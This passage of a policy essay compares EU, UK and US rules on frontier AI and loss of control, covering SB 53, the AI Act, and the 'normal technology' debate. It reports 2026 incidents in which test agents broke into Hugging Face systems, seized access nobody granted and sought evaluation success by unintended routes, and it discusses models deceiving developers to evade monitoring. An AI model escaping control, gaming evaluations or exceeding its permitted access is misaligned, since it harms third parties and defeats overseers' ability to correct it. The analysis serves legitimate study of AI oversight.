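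For general-purpose models, the AI Act bases safety duties on a model's capabilities rather than its intended purpose, so a provider cannot escape them by describing the model narrowly. The Commission supervises these models itself, through its AI Office, instead of leaving them to national market surveillance authorities. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

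Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the break with product law is smaller than it looks because systemic risk still depends on the provider's ability to foresee and list harms before deployment. He considers this impossible for an agent that can combine actions in ways nobody anticipated. The definition does refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it also covers "actual" effects, so harm that has already appeared counts even if no one foresaw it. The Commission also expects providers to assess risks continuously after release. Faroldi's objection is strongest for a first, irreversible failure, where the provider would have no earlier harm to learn from.

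### When the duties begin

The AI Act follows product law in applying its rules once a model reaches the market, but its new duties on systemic risk point to an earlier start. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, in order to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to *Recital 25*. But *Article 55* (2024) requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Several other provisions contain the same conflict.

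| Stage | Reasons to think there are no duties | Reasons to think there are duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Article 2(8) excludes development before market placement | Article 52 requires notice within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Training and testing | Article 2(8) applies, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or development | Article 55 covers risks from development |
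| Internal use of a finished model | The developer has not supplied the model to anyone else | Recital 97 treats some internal use as market placement |
| After release | None | Articles 53 and 55 apply in full |

The duty to notify is the best evidence that Article 2(8) is not absolute. Suppose a developer plans to run 20,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that speed. The run would use about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the threshold around day 15. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should make this estimate before the run starts, so the notice may be due before the model exists. This duty would make little sense if the whole Act applied only from release. A lawyer could still reply that Article 2(8) excludes the training but not the duty to give notice of it.

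The Commission's guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly, starting with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which the model acquires its general abilities. Under the guidelines, providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously throughout that lifecycle. This is a reasonable interpretation of "development" in Article 55, but the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

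One way to reconcile the two articles is to read Article 55 as applying retrospectively. A developer would have no enforceable duties during training, but at release it would have to show that it had dealt with the risks from that period. This reading is consistent with both texts and works for risks that remain in the finished model. It fails if an agent escapes during training, because the harm would occur before the duty applied, and a developer that never released the model might never have to account for the escape.

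Whether the Act covers internal use is even less certain. AI Frontiers' commentary says the Act does not cover models trained and used only for a company's own AI research, and calls this a crucial gap for loss of control. Apollo Research argues that the Act could apply once a developer deploys a system internally, or once anyone in the EU, including the developer's own staff, uses its output. Recital 97 gives this some support, because a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

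The Act's definition of "putting into service" limits this argument, because it covers a provider's own use only "in the Union". An American company that runs an unreleased model only for its researchers in California could say that it has done nothing in Europe. Apollo's interpretation is plausible for a company with European staff who use the model's output, but it depends heavily on where those employees work.

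The Commission's broad idea of a model may matter more in practice. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, before and after release. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March, then trains it further into a more autonomous agent and tests that agent internally in July. The Commission would consider the agent the same model, which is already on the market, so Article 2(8) would no longer seem to exclude the tests from the Act. If the company had built the agent from a new pre-training run, the exclusion could still apply. The company could therefore have continuous safety duties for one agent and possibly none for an equally capable one.

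## Use-based rules in Britain and the United States, and the state laws that name loss of control

France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that the risk of AI comes from how people apply it, but they lost most of that argument in Brussels. That view was already government policy in Britain. Existing regulators, such as those for lending or medical devices, usually enforce use-based rules. The United States arrived at a similar approach with less planning. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so federal agencies apply existing laws to AI in their fields.

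### Regulating the use, not the technology

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, and one of its headings is "Regulating the use – not the technology". Ministers declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. AI in critical infrastructure might do nothing more dangerous than spot scratches on machinery, they pointed out, and a clothing retailer's chatbot does not need the same rules as a similar one that helps with diagnosis. (If the first example was a dig at the EU, it was slightly unfair, because the draft AI Act covered only safety components in that area.)

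The main strength of this approach is that sector regulators already know the harms in their fields. A financial regulator has spent years learning how lenders mistreat borrowers, and it matters little to a borrower whether the mistreatment comes from a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model. A single AI regulator would have to learn this for every sector, and the government expected it to conflict with existing regulators.

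Use-based rules also last longer as technology changes. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and the rule applies in the same way whether the lender scores applicants with a points table on paper or a neural network. The EU's compute threshold became outdated much faster, since it came to cover every frontier model within two years. Writers who regard AI as a normal technology make a broader version of this argument.

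British regulators also told the government that a risk assessment should include the harm from not using AI, which people worried about AI safety tend to overlook. For example, a hospital without an AI tool misses cancers that the tool would have caught.

### How the FDA handles software that changes

Medical device regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how well a use-based rule can work. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing disease. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need FDA authorisation before selling them, and again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process suited pumps and scanners, whose designs change every few years, but makers of machine-learning software had to either submit a new application for each significant retraining or sell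 a model that never improved.

Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by allowing *predetermined change control plans*. In its application, the maker describes future changes to the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. In guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks, including the effects that several changes might have together.

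Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on head scans so that a specialist sees those patients first. Its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of strokes detected stays above 90%. The company tests the new version on 400 scans of stroke patients that it kept out of the training data, and the software flags 372 of them, or 93%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), about 2.5 percentage points, so the lower end is 90.5% and the company can release the update. With the same 93% on only 100 scans, the margin would be 5 points and the company could not release it yet. A real plan would also limit false alarms.

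The company cannot use the plan to turn its stroke software into a tool for finding tumours, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use. It must also report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA can order a recall. Its rules also cover some testing before sale, since a trial of a risky new device on patients generally needs the agency's permission.

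Deciding which updates need a new assessment is difficult in product law generally, but the FDA has a workable method for its own field. The method depends on everyone knowing what the software is for, so that the company can describe in advance what a better version would do and then measure whether it does it.

### A model with no regulator

Nobody could write such a plan for the office agent that logs in to a supplier's billing system. The agent is not a medical device, because no one intends it for medicine, nor is it a vehicle or a credit-scoring tool. A data protection authority might take an interest if the agent saw personal data. The police might too, but computer-crime laws generally require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access. Breaking into systems was not a use anyone had approved the agent for, so no regulator had the job of checking beforehand whether it would do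 so.

The British government defined AI in the White Paper by two characteristics. *Adaptivity* means that training often gives systems abilities their programmers did not directly envision, and *autonomy* means that some systems can make decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". Ministers wrote that together these can make a system's outputs difficult to "explain, predict, or control". This is close to a description of loss of control, which is strange in a policy that leaves the matter to regulators of particular uses.

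The government gave those regulators five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, which at first had no legal force. It conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. It still thought specific action was premature, and argued that giving too much responsibility to the developers of such models would hamper innovation.

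The government planned a central team to keep a register of risks that no regulator covered. Its work would include severe but unlikely risks, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The team could propose extending a regulator's remit, but the White Paper gave it no power over developers. Ministers also suggested compulsory reporting for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, an idea that American states later took much further.

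### British policy after the White Paper

A year later, the foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response* listed "autonomy risks" alongside misuse, but the government still intended to address them "in each sector". The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) criticised the lack of a bill or consultation some 20 months later.

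Ministers relied instead on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But voluntary access can be cut off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, and that by October the institute had only recently resumed testing some frontier models.

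In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by a system's "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The full definition, given in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), also requires that the system could seriously damage British security. It does not depend on how the system is used. The bill had no government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further. The government had also rejected a "kill switch" for use in emergencies.

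On 12 October Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The bill covers essential services such as energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers" and that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

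The clause that the government then tabled appears to go further than she feared. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. By her account, a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Britain's power over developers would therefore still depend on somebody using the model, so a model in testing that no essential service uses yet would probably stay outside it.

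None of this was law by the end of November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including weak controls on internal deployment and training, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was in danger of advancing beyond human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records his promise to seek an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. It also commits the government to passing the cyber bill, but does not mention a separate AI bill.

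### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the use-based argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully, and Newsom objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that still regulates developers regardless of how their models are used.

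SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 145 days to reach California's threshold, compared with 15 for the EU's. Most of the demanding duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

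The law is built around *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
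- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item makes loss of control a separate legal category, and the second partly overlaps with it. Neither requires the model to be a person. California uses its criminal law as a list of harmful acts, without requiring proof that the model or anyone else intended them. The definition depends on how severe the harm is, not on how long the loss of control lasts. An agent that escaped control for ten minutes and caused a $2 billion blackout would fit, but one that escaped permanently would fit only if it posed a material risk of harm on that scale.

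Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and "loss of control" that causes death or injury. The law does not define "loss of control".

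The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception does not count, so a developer need not report a model that hides from a monitor when instructed to, but may have to report one that falsifies its logs during ordinary programming work. This is a good rule about model propensity, although the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased.

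The other three definitions are too narrow. If an agent breaks into another company and causes $20 million of damage, but hurts no one and doesn't deceive its developer, the incident isn't reportable. The Hugging Face break-in was far below the catastrophic threshold, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. The FDA's reporting rule, which covers malfunctions that could cause serious injury if they happened again, would suit AI better.

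SB 53 is strongest on internal use, where the AI Act is unclear. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer reviews a model before deploying it or using it extensively internally. It must also cover risks from internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These duties apply even if the developer never releases the model.

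However, the developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for danger. The law requires the developer to follow the framework but sets few requirements for its content. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

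### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

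Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is modelled substantially on the other two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other states requires one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

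| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, after amendment | Terms modelled on California's |
| Object | The developer's handling of catastrophic risk, including internal use | Much the same, with a dedicated state office | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit |
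| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. That seems right for paperwork, since a company can publish one framework for all three. The audit could matter more than the other differences, because a developer that promises to monitor its internal agents would have to show an outsider that it does. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

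### Proposals in Congress

The state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

Several federal bills would go further than the state laws. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of the most advanced systems go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The tests would include loss-of-control scenarios. Soares reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, lawmakers proposed a kill switch that would let developers suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and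 pause AI development more generally until the country has safety rules.

President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites from the Financial Times. The new Congress sits from January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes, so binding federal rules on loss of control before 2029 would probably need his agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

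### The four questions

| Question | A pure use-based regime | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law regulate? | A use, such as finding strokes on scans | The company that develops a frontier model |
| When do duties begin? | When someone tests, sells or applies AI for a regulated use | Once a company begins training a large enough model, though some duties wait for release |
| Whose behaviour must the risk analysis cover? | The user's and the system's, within that use | The model's too, including evading control and circumventing oversight |
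| What stops the system? | The sector regulator can end that use | Nobody gains a power to order a halt |

The FDA can take the stroke software off the market, but it has no authority if the same underlying model misbehaves in an office. Under California's SB 53, developers are supposed to tell the state how they assess the risks of models they have not yet released, and the state could sue a developer for breaking its own safety promises. The law does not let any official order a developer to shut a model down, nor does it require the developer to have a shutdown method that the model cannot disable. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

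## The argument that AI is a normal technology, 2025 to 2026

The British and American governments arrived at use-based rules mostly for practical reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, provided a theory for the approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that it is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

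A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, predicted that the label "normal technology" would invite misinterpretation. The easiest mistake is to think that Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for special controls on AI. A reader can accept either their claim about how fast AI will change the world or their claim about where to intervene to keep it safe without accepting the other.

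### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting organisations to change how they work. Invention can be quick, but they expect the economic effects to take decades. After Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

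Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Regulators such as the FDA enforce caution with such tools.

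Outside such fields, people also use AI less intensively than headlines suggest, according to the same essay. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures support the point for chatbots in 2024, but they are weak evidence of how quickly companies will adopt agents.

### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about loss of control starts from the premise that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. Loss of control requires two steps: a capable system gains a great deal of power, and people then cannot control how it uses that power. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think the first step is very hard to prevent, so they concentrate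 on alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step.

The firm using the office agent would therefore not rely on the model's training to keep the agent out of a supplier's billing system. It would apply *least privilege*, a security principle under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires, so the agent could not read old emails containing passwords. A circuit breaker would stop the agent after an unusual number of logins, and the firm would make the agent's actions reversible where possible. The essay also recommends audits, real-time monitoring and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

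Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every action an AI takes, because they expect that the reviewer would start approving actions without properly checking them, or that the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. They think market forces will provide most of the incentive to control AI, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using, but they also want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

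Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that misalignment alone would lead to catastrophe. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that no organisation would let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable on minor ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too.

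Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. An agent that escapes and copies itself is a risk of this kind. They therefore do discuss the severe form of loss of control, but they think it unlikely enough that general defences, such as better cybersecurity, should come before restrictions on developing AI.

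### Resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Measures that build it include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. They reject *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing model weights. They expect such limits to need ever harsher enforcement, because the techniques are widely known and training costs keep falling. If only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model could also affect a large share of the products that use AI.

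They admit that some resilience policies, such as encouraging open models and competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but thought AI dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they answered that jobs and AI's dangers depend on different arguments. Slow adoption protects jobs, but it does not protect against attackers, who can misuse a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. The same reasoning applies to an agent that breaks out of a test, as one did two months later.

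The May essay also defines extraordinary interventions by three features: they restrict an activity because of anticipated harm that has not yet been observed, they burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

### The older debate over tools and agents

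The idea that AI could remain a tool is much older than the essay. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking it. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. In his terms, a *tool AI* calculates which action would best serve some aim and explains the result, while an *agent AI* takes the action. Karnofsky thought tool AI was safer and closer to how people normally build software.

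The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues on economic and technical grounds that companies would turn their tools into agents even if everyone agreed that tools were safer. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a competitor whose system acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. The recruitment agent illustrates the economic argument, since most of the cost of running it carefully is the time people spend checking its work.

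Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, defended a version of the tool view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services could develop new ones. Together they could give society superhuman abilities in every field without anyone building a single agent with long-term goals.

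Gwern's forecast has held up better, because the leading AI companies now sell agents. Drexler's proposal still makes sense as design advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor's controls resemble it, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI staying passive. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about Narayanan, who seems to expect more general AI eventually, but later than others do and only after long use in the real world.

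Gwern expects market competition to reward autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies will be tempted to hand over whole tasks, but they expect the resulting loss of control to discourage companies from going too far. Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on who bears the losses. A bank has a strong reason to restrain an agent that could lose the bank's own money, but a developer has less reason to restrain one that could damage another company, unless the law makes the developer pay for the damage.

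### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as the essay, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so fast that they outperform humans at virtually every task within a few years. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Their first objection is that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, AI companies can use their own models for research as soon as they are trained. If that research accelerates, capabilities could grow very quickly before banks and hospitals have changed. This is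 a good reply to anyone who infers from slow adoption that the danger will also come slowly.

On control, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. Good passwords keep out most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, so a spy agency also has to worry about whether its own employees secretly work for the other side, which is an alignment problem. The group agrees that external controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they gain time, but does not expect them to work against much more capable AI.

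The group also criticizes the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, yet the middle half of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 anywhere from 16% to 40%. In early 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The group is right that uncertainty about whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. In practice the two sides are closer than this criticism suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty.

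Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) disputes the comparison with earlier technologies, objecting that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether it is right.

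The two teams then tried to find out where they disagreed about the next few years, and at a workshop in July 2025 they largely failed. They published their agreements that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All of them consider alignment unsolved and expect evaluations to miss some misaligned behaviour. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not to give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also oppose letting current AI control critical systems autonomously. The main differences that remained were these:

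| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly limits AI's effects? | Learning from and adapting to the real world | Technical ability, until AI automates AI research |
| When might AI match top humans at virtually everything? | Not soon, and only through gradual use in the real world | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Would that be a normal technology? | Not if it arrived within a decade | No |
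| Can external controls work without alignment? | They can do much of the work | For weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones |

For legislators, the most important agreement is that independent auditors should regularly evaluate developers' frontier systems during training. The original essay approved of regulators who focus more on the use of AI than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency, and its authors also support these audits in the Asterisk text. A law that covered only the use of AI could not require such audits, because they examine a company before anyone has used its product.

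### After the incidents of 2026

On 14 September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, their response to the summer's break-ins. They write that AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents as alignment failures, while security specialists saw companies neglecting basic precautions. They think both groups have a point. Known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but decades-old security methods may not suffice for agents that keep improving. They call controlling agents "not a solved problem" but are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it.

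They want more research on control, and work to turn existing techniques into tools that companies can easily use. They also want AI companies to reorganise so that staff use those tools. They say policymakers should make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and that standards for how the companies govern themselves should be a main way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2025 they relied more on market forces and on regulators in each sector, and warned against making model developers responsible for risks in settings the developers could not foresee. The two positions are compatible, because a developer that tests an agent is also operating it.

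Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their claim about pace. In *The newsletter at a glance*, they list a June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The August essay relies on what its subtitle calls "early evidence from two case studies".

### What the incidents test

The incidents are very weak evidence about how fast AI will spread. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an internal research model, which organizations such as hospitals and banks could not have adopted. The incidents also do not show whether superintelligence is possible.

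They do count against the essay's view that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The harm came from a test inside one company and spread to another. Gradual adoption is also less of a safeguard than the essay implied, because it limits only the power that people deliberately grant. The agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained full control of at least one machine in live use there.

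The essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, the July agents were trying to satisfy an evaluation, and some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents looked for other ways to succeed and were alarmingly good at it. However, OpenAI was testing hacking skills under reduced safeguards, so these agents had abilities and freedom that a typical office agent would not.

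One expectation shared by both camps looks doubtful too. They wrote in the Asterisk text that until AI matched top humans, it would mostly function as a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. They did not define "long", but the agents' activity at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

The distinction between capability and power holds up fairly well after the incidents. If known controls would have prevented the break-in, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then OpenAI could have stopped it without first solving alignment. But a control has to work in practice. The Hindustan Times reports that Hugging Face's systems were compromised on 11–13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. Axios reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to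 respond sooner.

Market forces did not ensure good control before the episode, even though OpenAI had the money and expertise to provide it. OpenAI did pause some model work and delay a release afterwards, at a commercial cost. But Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so it is hard to blame one careless company. Experts interviewed for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) saw gaps in both security and alignment.

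Whether misalignment could lead to catastrophe is still an open question. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the conference covered in the Hindustan Times that significant loss of control was already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. Mint's column *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* responds to descriptions of the agents as a kind of civilisation by arguing that they had no ambition or loyalty and were only optimising for the goal people had set them. The column rightly warns against imagining human motives, but their absence does little to reduce the danger, because a system that breaks into a company when doing so might improve its score needs the same containment as one that acts out of malice.

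### Pace and policy

The case for regulating how developers test their models does not depend on how quickly AI transforms the economy. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this will take decades, a developer could lose control of a model during a test next month, and a rule that depends on how people use AI would not apply. If they are wrong and change comes faster, least privilege and monitoring would still be worth requiring, but those controls might no longer be enough, and legislators would have less time to learn from early failures.

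Such regulation could also pass the test in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of May 2026. For example, a law requiring permits for testing agents with hacking skills, like those for prototype aircraft, would be fairly ordinary regulation by their criteria. Such tests have already caused harm, the developer running the test would be directly responsible for any more, and a parliament could pass the law in the normal way. A general ban on training more capable models would be much harder to justify by those criteria, because it would restrict companies on the basis of harm that nobody has yet seen.

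## The 2025 Code of Practice and its duties on loss of control

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives no method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides one, and its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control.

### A voluntary way to comply

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign and follow the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories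 released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55.

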